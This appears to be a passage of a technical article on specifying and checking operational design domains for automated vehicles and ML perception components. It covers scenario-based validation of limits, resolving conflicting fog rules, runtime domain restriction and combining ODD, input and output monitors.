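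The parking specification is consistent but incomplete. It lists puddles and snow as unsupported surfaces but not ice, so it accepts an icy 13 m space on the shoulder of a curve. A solver could return this space as an example of a permitted situation, and a person who saw it might notice the omission. But the solver doesn't select for examples that would worry an engineer, so it could just as well return a dry space.

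A solver also uses only the facts about the world that the formulas contain. If a specification requires falling snow and a temperature of at least 25 °C, the consistency check passes, although no car will encounter those conditions. Engineers can add a constraint that links snow to temperature, but a wrong constraint can hide real conflicts. For example, snow sometimes falls at 1 °C. If engineers add the rule that it never snows above 0 °C, the solver will no longer report two limits that conflict only in snow at 1 °C.

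Finally, the situation check depends on accurate perception. If a neural network classifies snow on the shoulder as dry asphalt, the solver will apply the rules correctly to the wrong input and allow the car to park there.

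## Checking the boundaries against example scenarios

A solver would accept a specification written for the wrong vehicle, as long as its statements did not contradict each other. Checking whether the limits match what the engineers intended requires comparing them with a second source of information about the ODD. Sicking and colleagues propose using a collection of example scenarios.

### Two descriptions of the same domain

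The method describes the ODD both as limits on attributes and as a set of concrete scenarios. For a model that processes traffic images, the attributes might include the type of traffic, the lighting, and the number and positions of road users. People sort the scenarios into inside, outside and borderline. The team then checks whether each scenario falls on the side of the limits where people put it, and corrects the limits if necessary.

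A limit such as "at most 5 mm of rain per hour" applies to every situation, including ones nobody has imagined, but it covers only rain. A scenario describes a single situation but includes everything in the scene, even things missing from the list of attributes. People can judge that a scene is too difficult for the system before they can name what makes it difficult. When such a scene falls within the limits, the contradiction can reveal a missing attribute, which neither the limits nor the scenarios would reveal alone.

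The comparison works best if the people who collect the scenarios have not seen the limits. Someone who has just written "at most 5 mm" will probably think of scenes with 4 mm and 6 mm of rain. Sicking and colleagues recommend that experts work independently on a later step, writing acceptance criteria, to reduce blind spots, though they do not ask for separate teams at this one. If the people who set the limits overlook 20% of the conditions that matter, the people who collect the scenarios overlook 30%, and their oversights are independent, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the conditions are missed by both groups. If the same people do both jobs, they will probably overlook the same conditions both times.

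Everyone also has to agree that "inside" means engineers designed the system for the scene, not that the system happens to cope with it.

### What a mismatch suggests

| Result of the comparison | Most likely explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|
| An inside scenario lies beyond the limits | A threshold is too strict | The judgement is too optimistic |
| An outside scenario lies within the limits | A threshold is too loose, or an attribute is missing | The judgement is too cautious |
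| Two scenarios have equal attribute values but opposite judgements | An attribute is missing | The judgements are inconsistent |
| A borderline scenario is far from every limit | A threshold is wrong, or an attribute is missing | The scenario is not really borderline |
| The limits and judgements agree | No evidence of an error | Both descriptions have the same error |

The most informative result is two scenes with the same attribute values but opposite judgements, because no change to the thresholds can resolve the conflict. The limits depend only on the attribute values α(x) of a scene x, so if α(x) = α(y), x and y are either both inside the limits or both outside.

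Two scenes rarely have exactly the same measured values, but a weaker test often works. Suppose a specification sets a maximum for rain and a minimum for light. If a scene judged outside the domain has less rain and more light than one judged inside, any thresholds that admit the second scene also admit the first. The team then has to add an attribute or reconsider a judgement.

Software can do the comparison. Skoglund and colleagues require an ODD language to support automatic checks of whether a scenario stays within bounds. Software can also suggest scenarios. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes a similar method for designing programs, in which a language model proposes a short sequence of actions that would break a rule of the program, and the user classifies it as acceptable or not. Each new proposal must differ from earlier ones in its final action or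 in the observable state just before it, because the program can react only to those. The same requirement would be bad for ODDs because it would exclude scenes that differ from earlier ones only in something the attributes do not describe, and those scenes reveal missing attributes.

### An invented example

Suppose engineers have designed a camera-based pedestrian detector for daylight and up to moderate rain. One team specifies at most 5 mm of rain per hour and at least 500 lux of light, measured by an upward-facing sensor on the roof. Another team, which has not seen these limits, collects and judges eight scenes.

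| Scene | Rain (mm/h) | Light (lux) | Judgement | According to the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dry street at midday | 0 | 50,000 | Inside | Inside |
| 2. Drizzle on an overcast morning | 1 | 5,000 | Inside | Inside |
| 3. Steady rain on an overcast afternoon | 6 | 3,000 | Inside | **Outside** |
| 4. Cloudburst | 30 | 1,000 | Outside | Outside |
| 5. Country road at night | 0 | 1 | Outside | Outside |
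| 6. Dry street at dusk | 0 | 450 | Borderline | Just outside |
| 7. Wet road after rain, low sun behind the car | 0 | 10,000 | Inside | Inside |
| 8. The same road and time, driving towards the sun | 0 | 10,000 | Outside | **Inside** |

Scenes 3 and 8 do not match. For scene 3, either the rain limit or the judgement is wrong, and the table cannot show which. The teams check the design documents and find that the engineers designed the detector for rain of up to 8 mm per hour. Somebody had copied the limit of 5 from an older version, so the teams raise it to 8.

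Changing a threshold cannot fix scene 8, because scene 7 has the same rain and light but the opposite judgement. Even without scene 7, the team could have noticed the problem by comparing scene 8 with scene 2, which has more rain and less light but is inside. An upper limit on light would not help either, since it would also exclude the bright street in scene 1.

When asked about scene 8, the second team explains that the sun shines into the camera and reflects off the wet road, which hides pedestrians. The missing attribute is glare. The University of York's guidance includes a similar example of a vehicle whose cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, in which case the ODD should describe the lighting in detail.

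The first team therefore excludes wet roads when the sun is less than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel. The revised specification matches all the scenes, with scene 6 still close to the limit. This shows that the changes have not broken anything, but it is weak evidence that the new limit is right, since the team wrote it to fit these scenes. The second team therefore adds two more:

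- Scene 9: a dry road, driving towards a low sun. The team judges it outside, but the revised limits admit it.
- Scene 10: a wet road, driving towards a low sun behind thick cloud. The team judges it inside, but the revised limits exclude it.

The first team had mentioned wet roads only because its one example of glare had a wet road. The team now excludes direct sun less than 15° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel, whatever the road surface. This version fits all ten scenes. A car can calculate the sun's position from its clock, location and heading before it turns into a street, but it needs a sensor to detect whether cloud is covering the sun.

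### The wider domain of an uncertainty estimator

Sicking and colleagues devised the method for uncertainty estimators. An estimator's ODD is usually wider than the model's because the car most needs a warning when the input is unfamiliar. The model's ODD can still serve as the core of the estimator's ODD.

Each scene therefore needs two judgements, one for the model and one for the estimator. In the invented example, they might look like this:

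| Scene | Detector | Estimator | What the estimator should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle on an overcast morning | Inside | Inside | Uncertainty that matches the detector's actual errors |
| Driving towards a low sun | Outside | Inside | High uncertainty |
| Lens completely covered in mud | Outside | Outside | Nothing reliable, so another check must detect the fault |

If the team reused its judgements about the detector for the estimator, it would exclude glare from the estimator's ODD and might never test whether the estimator warns about it. The team also needs borderline scenes both where the detector stops being reliable and where the estimator does.

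For tests inside the model's ODD, Sicking and colleagues suggest reusing the data that measured the model's performance. Tests in the outer region need data that differ from the training data, such as real images for a model trained on simulated ones. Another example they give is StreetHazards, a set of simulated traffic scenes containing random objects such as sheep and aeroplanes. They also suggest varying one attribute across the ODD's boundary, for instance by moving a pedestrian further away and checking how the quality of the estimates changes. Varying one attribute at a time misses more complicated scenes, so they also want experts to assemble critical scenarios, starting from those collected for the ODD.

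Sicking and colleagues expect an estimator to work in this wider region if it captures the uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data, but a model's own confidence score may not capture it. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then used one to classify 10,000 images of clothing. It gave some digit a probability of at least 95% for about 4,000 of these images, a problem that a test using only digits could not have revealed.

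One remedy they describe is to divide the network's raw scores xᵢ by a constant T before converting them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

Suppose a picture of a shirt gets a score of 6 for the digit 8 and 0 for the other nine digits. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowers the network's confidence that the shirt is an 8 from 98% to 45%. For a clearly written digit that scores 12 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, confidence falls only from almost 100% to 86%. With T = 3, a cut-off of 60% would therefore reject the shirt and keep the digit. Cheng and colleagues found that these settings filtered out many of the clothing images while preserving performance on digits. But an engineer who has only digit images cannot test whether the cut-off rejects other kinds of images.

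Practitioners also find such limits hard to set. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), five people reported difficulty defining metrics for monitoring machine learning models. A particular problem was the unclear relation between a model's confidence and its correct behaviour.

### Later uses of similar methods

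Sicking and colleagues illustrate the comparison with their drawing of an input plane with an uninterpretable axis, but they did not test it in an experiment. In the drawing, every example already lies on the correct side of the limits. In *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schallau and Naujokat call it an open question whether scenario-based testing can assess ODDs.

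The closest later method is for farm machines. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), Felske, Redenius and colleagues compare an ODD with a set of scenarios, revise either or both, and repeat until the ODD is stable. Their constructed example is a tractor that has to detect people while tilling fields anywhere in Europe, day and night, as long as no rain, snow or hail is falling.

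One scenario is set in the foothills of the Alps, but the specification has no limit on slope, so a limit of 10% is added. In another, a pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field. The specification bans falling snow but not snow on the ground, so snow on the ground is excluded too. In a second round, a scene in dense fog leads to a limit on visibility. These omissions are plausible, and they are easy to see once someone describes a concrete scene.

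Another of their revisions is a mistake. In one scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The hypothetical software might classify people of 2 m or taller as trees, so Felske and colleagues exclude people that tall from the ODD. This removes the mismatch but leaves the danger, because the tractor cannot keep tall people off a field. It also cannot detect that it has left its ODD, because it classifies the person as a tree. The farmer could fence the field, or the engineers could improve the detector. Sun takes the second approach in *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, using repeated rounds of training to make vision models more robust and extract edge cases.

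Felske and colleagues also allow engineers to change a scenario that crosses a limit. This is reasonable if the scenario was unrealistic, but a team in a hurry could remove every mismatch this way, and the scenarios would no longer be an independent check. The example shows how the procedure works, but not how many errors it would find in a real specification, because the same researchers invented both the limits and the scenarios.

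Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated parking runs instead of human judgements. Their initial table set no limit on sun angle, but the rules they learned from the runs differ for angles above and below 0.19. This resembles the glare example, although they had already listed sun angle among the conditions that affect obstacle detection, so the runs supplied a limit for a known attribute. The same rules contain a contradiction and implausible fog limits, so the value of 0.19 also needs checking. Simulated runs can show where a system fails, but engineers still have to decide which conditions they designed it for.

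Scenarios can also be the starting point for an ODD. Belcaid and colleagues developed the ODD of their drone detector from scenarios provided by domain experts, which included attributes such as the sun's position. This is a good way to find attributes, but the team would need new scenarios to check the resulting limits independently.

The scenarios need checking too. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* calls for evidence that the set of scenarios is valid, which can come from producing them systematically and reviewing them. This is especially important when software generates the scenarios, because it can produce invalid test inputs. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) compares automated checks of generated inputs with human assessors' judgements.

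### What agreement is worth

Suppose a team collects 300 inside scenarios and the limits admit all of them. Let q be the share of all inside situations that the limits wrongly exclude. If the 300 scenarios are independent and representative of the situations that the system is meant to handle, the bound for test points in a bin applies here too. With 95% confidence,

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the limits wrongly exclude at most about 1% of inside situations.

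A single mismatch among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

If the team expects some mismatches, it can plan the number of scenarios with a formula that Wiesbrock gives for failure rates. Let p be the rate the team expects and p₀ the highest rate it would accept. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good specification and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one, it needs about

n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

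scenarios. For p = 1% and p₀ = 2%, that is about 1,550.

The 1% bound applies only to situations that the limits wrongly exclude. Wrongly admitting a situation is usually more dangerous. To measure how often that happens, the team has to draw a random sample of the situations that the limits admit and ask people whether each one belongs inside the domain. If they judge 300 situations and place none outside, then, again with 95% confidence, people would place at most about 1% of all admitted situations outside.

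Even that result can miss a serious gap. If driving towards a low sun makes up 0.3% of the permitted situations, there is a 41% chance that a random sample of 300 includes none. The bound is also much weaker for any particular condition. If only 15 of the 300 scenes have wet roads, the upper bound for wet roads is 18%. If a group of situations needs its own guarantee, Wiesbrock recommends restricting the distribution to that group and applying the test criteria there.

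Borderline scenarios chosen by the team do not support such a bound, because their proportions depend on what the team thought of. A team could collect 300 scenes with 4 to 6 mm of rain per hour, find that they all match the limits, and still know nothing about glare. But one well-chosen scene with a low sun can reveal a fault that 300 random scenes might miss, so it makes sense to collect both kinds and calculate the mismatch rate only from the random ones.

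The calculation also assumes that people judge the scenes correctly. If neither team knows that glare hides pedestrians, both will treat a drive towards the low sun as an ordinary sunny evening. Such scenes will then count as agreement, however many the sample contains.

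## What to do when parts of a specification conflict

Once a solver query or a set of example scenes has revealed a conflict, someone has to decide what to change. A simplified example uses the fog rule that ASAM's concept paper encodes in two notations. One document allows a car to drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog. The other also allows up to 80 km/h but excludes heavy fog at any speed. At 30 km/h in heavy fog, the car is inside its ODD under the first document and outside it under the second.

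### Finding the cause

The conflict could come from the wording, a threshold, a missing attribute or a difference in what two parties want. A quick way to find out which is to show the people who wrote the conflicting parts the same few scenes, such as an empty road in daylight with a visibility of 150 m and the car driving at 30 km/h.

| How the authors judge the scenes | Likely cause | What to do |
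|---|---|---|
| They agree on every scene | Wording | Rewrite the statement that doesn't match their judgement |
| They disagree only within some range of visibility | Threshold | Check the design documents and tests, then agree on a number |
| They answer that it depends on something the specification doesn't mention | Missing attribute | Add the attribute |
| They agree on what the car can do but not on whether it should drive | Different aims | Refer the decision to whoever is accountable for the risk |

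The conflict in ASAM's case comes from wording. The sentence that both notations translate allows low speeds in heavy fog, so the remedy is to correct the notation that excludes them. A general rule that exclusions take precedence would permanently exclude those speeds because of a translation error.

The same conflict could have other causes. If one team calls fog heavy below 244 m of visibility and the other below 60 m, they will disagree about the scene with 150 m of visibility but not about one with 30 m. Or one team may be thinking of daylight and the other of night, when the fog reflects the car's own headlights.

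People can agree on the facts and still have different aims. In slides from the German Aerospace Center, Mut distinguishes a system's capability, which its developer determines, from its ODD, which a third party controls. In the example, braking force goes up to 3 kN in the capability and up to 2 kN in the ODD. Both limits can be right, because a system need not be used to its full capability. But an ODD that exceeds the capability would be an error, for example if an operator who wants to run a service in fog includes it in the ODD when the car cannot drive in it.

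### Choosing between existing statements

Many authors will want to let exclusion override inclusion. If P is the set of situations that at least one statement permits and F the set that at least one forbids, the domain becomes

D = P \ F

If exclusions always override permissions, the car may not drive in heavy fog at all. This rule is easy to program and settles conflicts without discussion. But it lets a careless exclusion override a carefully considered permission, and it prevents anyone from writing exceptions to an exclusion. For example, if one statement bans junctions and another permits T-junctions, the car has to avoid T-junctions too.

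A stricter rule keeps only what all sources permit:

D = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Here Pᵢ is the set that source i permits under a restrictive default. Both rules give the same result for fog, but they differ when a source omits a condition. If the first document permits tunnels and the second doesn't mention them, exclusion-first keeps tunnels and the stricter rule drops them. The stricter rule protects against a permission that only one author considered, but it shrinks the domain quickly as sources are added. If each of five sources accidentally and independently leaves out 10% of the intended domain, only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, remains.

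Ranking the sources can preserve a permission that another source contradicts. If the first document is the approved design specification and the second is an old test plan, the design specification should take precedence, and 30 km/h in heavy fog is inside the domain. But a rank reflects authority or date, so the higher-ranked document may still be wrong. Another option is to rank specific statements above general ones, which is how most people read "80 km/h, but 40 in heavy fog". This fails when neither statement is more specific, as with one limit for fog and another for motorways.

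### Changing the description

ISO's format allows conditional statements, so authors can often replace two conflicting statements with one that has a condition. For instance, they could permit driving in heavy fog only in daylight and at up to 40 km/h. The car can then still operate in some heavy fog, but it has to check the light as well as the fog, and engineers have to test both sides of the new limit.

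With several such conditions, it may be clearer to split the domain into operating modes, here a normal mode up to 80 km/h and a fog mode up to 40 km/h. ASAM insists that a feature has only one ODD, so both modes belong to the same ODD. A car that enters a fog bank at 80 km/h is in neither mode. Slowing to 40 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds, in which the car travels 93 m. The specification therefore needs a rule for the transition, or the car will leave its ODD whenever it enters fog at more than 40 km/h.

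Another option is to refine the coarse attribute. For their parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance divide fog into five bands of visibility, of which the lowest two are 60 to 244 m and below 60 m. Suppose the two people who wrote the fog rule both call any visibility below 244 m heavy fog. They may find that one was thinking of 60 to 244 m and the other of below 60 m, and agree to permit 30 km/h only in the 60 to 244 m band.

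A rough calculation supports a limit of this kind. With a reaction time t of one second and braking b of 4 m/s², the stopping distance from speed v is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

This gives stopping distances of 17 m at 30 km/h and 27 m at 40 km/h. A car that relies on its cameras can therefore stop within the visible distance when visibility is 60 m, but not when it is 15 m.

Refinement requires the car to measure visibility instead of just recognising fog. New bands can also introduce conflicts. In the same table of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, medium speed runs from 31 to 60 km/h and high speed starts at 60 km/h, so a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h is in both bands.

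### Changing the system or referring the decision

If the car can't handle heavy fog but people need it to, the engineers could add a radar, train the detector on foggy images and test the result. Of the ways to resolve the conflict, only this one makes the car more capable, but it is usually the slowest and most expensive. Until the tests are complete, heavy fog has to stay outside the operational design domain.

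How much hardware the change requires depends on what the car must do in the fog. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) makes this point about faults, distinguishing three policies for what the car does after one: continue normally, continue with reduced driving ability, or only carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. Preserving some driving ability may need different hardware from just stopping.

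Ferreira and Fallahi's method rejects every design that lacks a required capability before it compares costs, so lower costs can never make up for a lack of safety. It also checks each direction around the vehicle separately. In the fog example, a radar that covers only the road ahead might be enough for following a lane but not for changing lanes. They tried the method on an invented vehicle, and the best design reduced lifecycle costs by 5.55%. The costs were illustrative, so this figure is not evidence about real cars.

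The last option is to refer the decision to someone who is accountable for the risk and has the authority to make it. Suppose fog would stop a hospital shuttle on twelve mornings a year. Engineers can estimate the risk of a collision at 30 km/h and the number of missed appointments, but how to weigh one against the other isn't an engineering question. Referral takes time, so the specification needs an interim rule, and the natural choice is to exclude the disputed conditions.

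The table shows which situations each repair admits if heavy fog means visibility below 244 m.

| Repair | 30 km/h, 150 m visibility, day | 30 km/h, 150 m visibility, night | 30 km/h, 15 m visibility, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion overrides inclusion | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Keep only what both documents permit | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Rank the first document higher | Inside | Inside | Inside |
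| Rank the second document higher | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Add the condition "in daylight" | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Permit only visibility of 60 m or more | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Add radar and test it in all heavy fog | Inside, after the tests | Inside, after the tests | Inside, after the tests |
| Refer the decision | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision | Depends on the decision |

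Every repair that gives a definite answer removes the contradiction. But either ranking the first document higher or adding the daylight condition would still allow driving at 30 km/h with 15 m of visibility, where a car without radar could not stop in time. Engineers can combine repairs, for example by requiring both daylight and 60 m of visibility.

### What caution costs

Real systems exclude heavy fog. Shakeri's *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* lists it among the conditions in which an earlier version of DRIVE PILOT asked the driver to take over, even though that version drove at no more than 60 km/h. Excluding the disputed situations also has drawbacks, although it seems the safe choice.

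One drawback is lost service, as with the hospital shuttle, and another is frequent handovers. If patches of fog and clear air alternate every two minutes, a driver could need to take control 15 times an hour. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes such handover rules as a trade-off between delay and false alarms, limited by how much work people can manage. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. The system might hand over when visibility falls below 244 m but offer to resume only above 300 m, which reduces service slightly but causes fewer interruptions.

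The most serious drawback is that the vehicle may stop in a dangerous place. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that stopping, or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, does not necessarily make the risk acceptable. *Automated vehicles* (2026) discusses a vehicle that has stopped in its lane because it reached the edge of its ODD. The operator must then decide whether it is too risky to move the vehicle slowly to the hard shoulder while outside its ODD. A vehicle on the hard shoulder can stay there for a while without an immediate decision.

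A car that stops in its lane in fog may be in more danger than one that continues at 30 km/h, since other drivers can't see it until they are close. Excluding a condition from the ODD therefore reduces risk only if the car's response to leaving the ODD is less dangerous than driving on. Before a trip, the car can stay parked. It therefore makes sense to have separate rules for the two cases. The car may not set out in heavy fog, but if fog forms on the way, it may continue at up to 40 km/h to the next safe stopping place. Engineers have to design and test the car for that short drive.

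### Recording the decision

Whoever settles a conflict should record the original statements, the cause of the conflict, the chosen repair, the reason for it and the person responsible. If the specification contains only "no heavy fog" and the manufacturer adds radar five years later, nobody will know whether the ban was due to the old cameras or a regulator's demand. With a record, engineers can tell whether the reason still applies.

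The record also helps prevent the same conflict from returning. ASAM says toolchains should include checkers so that combining files does not introduce inconsistencies, but a checker can't determine why someone removed a statement. Without the record, an engineer who finds the old permission in a supplier's file might add it again.

Data, tests and the monitor have to change along with the text. ASAM lists comparing two versions of an ODD among the needs of data scientists, who have to find out which scenarios an edit added or removed:

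added = D_new \ D_old

removed = D_old \ D_new

If the team now permits 30 km/h in fog with at least 60 m of visibility, it needs training images for the added scenarios and needs to test normal driving in them. If it bans heavy fog instead, it uses the removed scenarios to test whether the car notices the fog and responds safely.

When a team widens the domain, it should update the monitor last, so that the car doesn't drive in fog before anyone has tested it in fog. When the team narrows the domain, it should update the monitor first.

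In their runway study, Dario and colleagues followed good practice by removing images outside the ODD's ranges for position and orientation before training the network. But their ODD monitor still can't enforce the written ban on fog.

### When the monitor has no clear answer

People can't resolve a conflict in the specification while the car is operating, so its responses have to be ready in advance. These must include responses to conflicts that no one found beforehand and to attributes the car can't measure.

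*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying five things for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the authority that confirms or resolves the event. For fog, the assumption might be that visibility is at least 60 m, the signal a camera estimate updated twice a second, and the response to slow down at once and call a remote operator within ten seconds.

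An ODD monitor needs an "unknown" output as well as "inside" and "outside". If the visibility estimate is 100 to 400 m, the monitor can't determine whether the fog counts as heavy. This matters at 70 km/h, because that speed is permitted only when visibility is above 244 m. At 40 km/h the car is inside its ODD either way, under the rule that permits fog down to 60 m, so it can slow down without resolving the uncertainty. Slowing down does not help if the estimate is 30 to 100 m, because visibility below 60 m is outside the ODD at any speed.

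Probabilities offer another way to handle missing values. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on each other, to calculate confidence from whatever attributes the car has observed. Sun similarly uses failure probabilities from earlier testing to improve warnings during driving. The risk is that an average hides the bad case. Suppose a detector works with probability 0.98 in light fog and 0.80 in heavy fog, and the car puts the chance of heavy fog at 30%. The combined probability is

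0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 ≈ 0.93

A threshold of 0.9 would let the car carry on, although 0.80 is too low if the fog really is heavy.

### Restricting the domain during operation

Slowing down in uncertain fog is a simple case of restricting the domain while the system is running. The idea goes back at least to 2018, when Colwell proposed it in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*. Colwell and four colleagues also published a conference paper on it that year. The vehicle keeps a copy of its ODD and, after a fault, restricts it to what the remaining functions can handle. It can then respond in a way that suits the fault instead of always stopping. Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept.

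*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, by Mut, Sauter and colleagues, applies the same idea to a car whose brakes have partly failed. The system can lower the maximum speed or keep a larger distance from other traffic. Braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is speed and b is deceleration, so if b halves, the car has to slow by a factor of √2 to stop in the same distance, for instance from 80 to 57 km/h. If the system finds no suitable restricted domain, it may still have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The two-page abstract reports no tests. The hard part is finding a suitable restriction quickly enough while the car is moving.

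Someone outside the vehicle can also impose the restriction. The NDS Association describes the NDS.Live map specification as letting a server mark roads or lanes as allowed or prohibited, with human supervision where necessary, and the vehicle applies the result. A control room could close a foggy valley this way before any car reaches it. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists outdated information and connection failures among the ways monitoring can fail, and requires essential protection to remain available locally.

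### Switching between components

When one component is outside its ODD, another may still be inside its own. Torens, Schirmer and Durak present a method from the German Aerospace Center for switching between sensors or machine learning components whose ODDs partly overlap, in *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*. Their example is an air taxi or cargo drone with a laser (LiDAR) altimeter that works from 0 to 30 m above the ground and a GPS altimeter that works from 15 to 1,000 m.

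The method lists every state the aircraft could reach next from its current state, then activates enough components to ensure that at least one will be valid in each of those states.

| Altitude now | Possible altitudes next | Basic rule activates | Power-saving rule activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5, 10 or 15 m | Both | LiDAR |
| 25 m | 20, 25 or 30 m | Both | LiDAR |
| 30 m | 25, 30 or 35 m | Both | GPS |
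| 35 m | 30, 35 or 40 m | Both | GPS |

When several active components are valid, the system can choose between them using a fixed order of priority. In this case, LiDAR comes first because it is more accurate. The method forwards exactly one measurement, unlike sensor fusion, which combines several into a new one.

The approach could also make certification easier. Torens and colleagues describe two networks that detect people on the ground, one for altitudes up to 20 m and one for 20 to 50 m. An engineer could add a third for 40 to 60 m without retraining or recertifying the first two. In the fog example, a car might similarly switch from a camera-based detector to one that uses radar.

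In some states, no component is valid. Torens and colleagues suggest preventing the aircraft from entering such states or adding a component that covers them, and leave failures to emergency procedures. Their altimeter example has such a gap, but they don't discuss it because they consider only altitude. The LiDAR also requires more than 40% battery, and the GPS altimeter isn't valid below 15 m. A drone landing with 35% battery would therefore have no valid altimeter for the last 15 m of its descent. The battery limit presumably saves power, but it would be better to lift it during landing.

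The method also assumes that components switch on and off instantly. A real sensor or network may need time to start, so the system would have to look further ahead. Torens and colleagues plan flight tests and want to relax this assumption.

If neither restriction nor switching works, the system has to hand over control to a person or stop. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed how practitioners handle violations and errors, with 34 respondents on this question. Notifying a human operator was the most common approach (30%), ahead of handing over control (20%) and treating the event like a system failure (14%). Notification alone is enough only if the system stays safe until someone reads it.

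### Monitoring conditions, inputs and outputs

An ODD monitor checks named conditions, so it can miss problems that nobody named. Dario and colleagues therefore combine three monitors in their study of runway detection:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and orientation.
- The input monitor checks four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects values that were extreme or absent in the training images.
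- The output monitor compares values in the network's last internal layer with those from correct detections during training.

Engineers can verify the ODD monitor's rules directly, and the monitor can reject an image before the network runs. The input monitor can also reject unfamiliar images at that stage, but it doesn't take into account whether the network handles them correctly. The output monitor looks for signs of an actual error, so it can only run after the network.

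The table gives results for the 2,212 original test images. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last can be calculated from them.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
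| Output | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors catch nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 8.2 percentage points of errors, compared with 9.7 for the monitors. The output monitor alone achieves almost the same error rate among accepted images while rejecting only 11%. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

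The comparison changes when the researchers add fog, blur or noise to the images, which the ODD monitor can't detect.

| Change | Error rate without a monitor | Input monitor: errors missed | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Output monitor: errors missed | Output monitor: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
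| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The input monitor catches nearly all the errors in strong fog by rejecting 95% of the images. The output monitor keeps most of the correct results but misses most of the errors. Neither detects medium frosted blur well, perhaps because the blur changes the four image properties too little.

The specification determines whether the 66.6% in fog is a loss. The written ODD excludes fog, so a monitor that enforces it should reject every foggy image, even when the network finds the runway. The study counts those cases as lost correct results. If engineers used that figure to tune the monitor, they would gradually readmit fog without anyone deciding to.

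### When two monitors disagree

If the ODD monitor classifies the car as inside its domain but the input monitor flags the images as unfamiliar, the car should treat the warning as real for the moment and slow down or switch to another component. Afterwards, engineers should look for an attribute missing from the specification. The warning may also be a false alarm, and Salvi and colleagues point out that unnecessary interventions make perception less available.

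In the opposite case, the ODD monitor reports fog too heavy for the domain while the other two monitors detect no problem. The car should still respond as if it were outside the domain. The engineers did not design or test it for this fog, and the output monitor's record in the landing study shows that a lack of warnings from it is weak evidence of safety. If this happens often and the recordings show good performance, the team can consider widening the domain through the same process as any other change.

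Two monitors can also disagree about one attribute. If one sensor reports 50 m of visibility and another 300 m, the car should first check whether each sensor is working within its own ODD. If both are, it should use the lower value until it has better information.

A single rejected image doesn't have to cause a handover, because the next one may be fine. But a car at 30 km/h travels about 17 m during a two-second wait, roughly the distance it needs to stop. The car can slow down immediately and hand over only if the disagreement lasts. The operator should also log short disagreements, because a rising number of interventions can indicate shrinking safety margins even when no single event is a failure.
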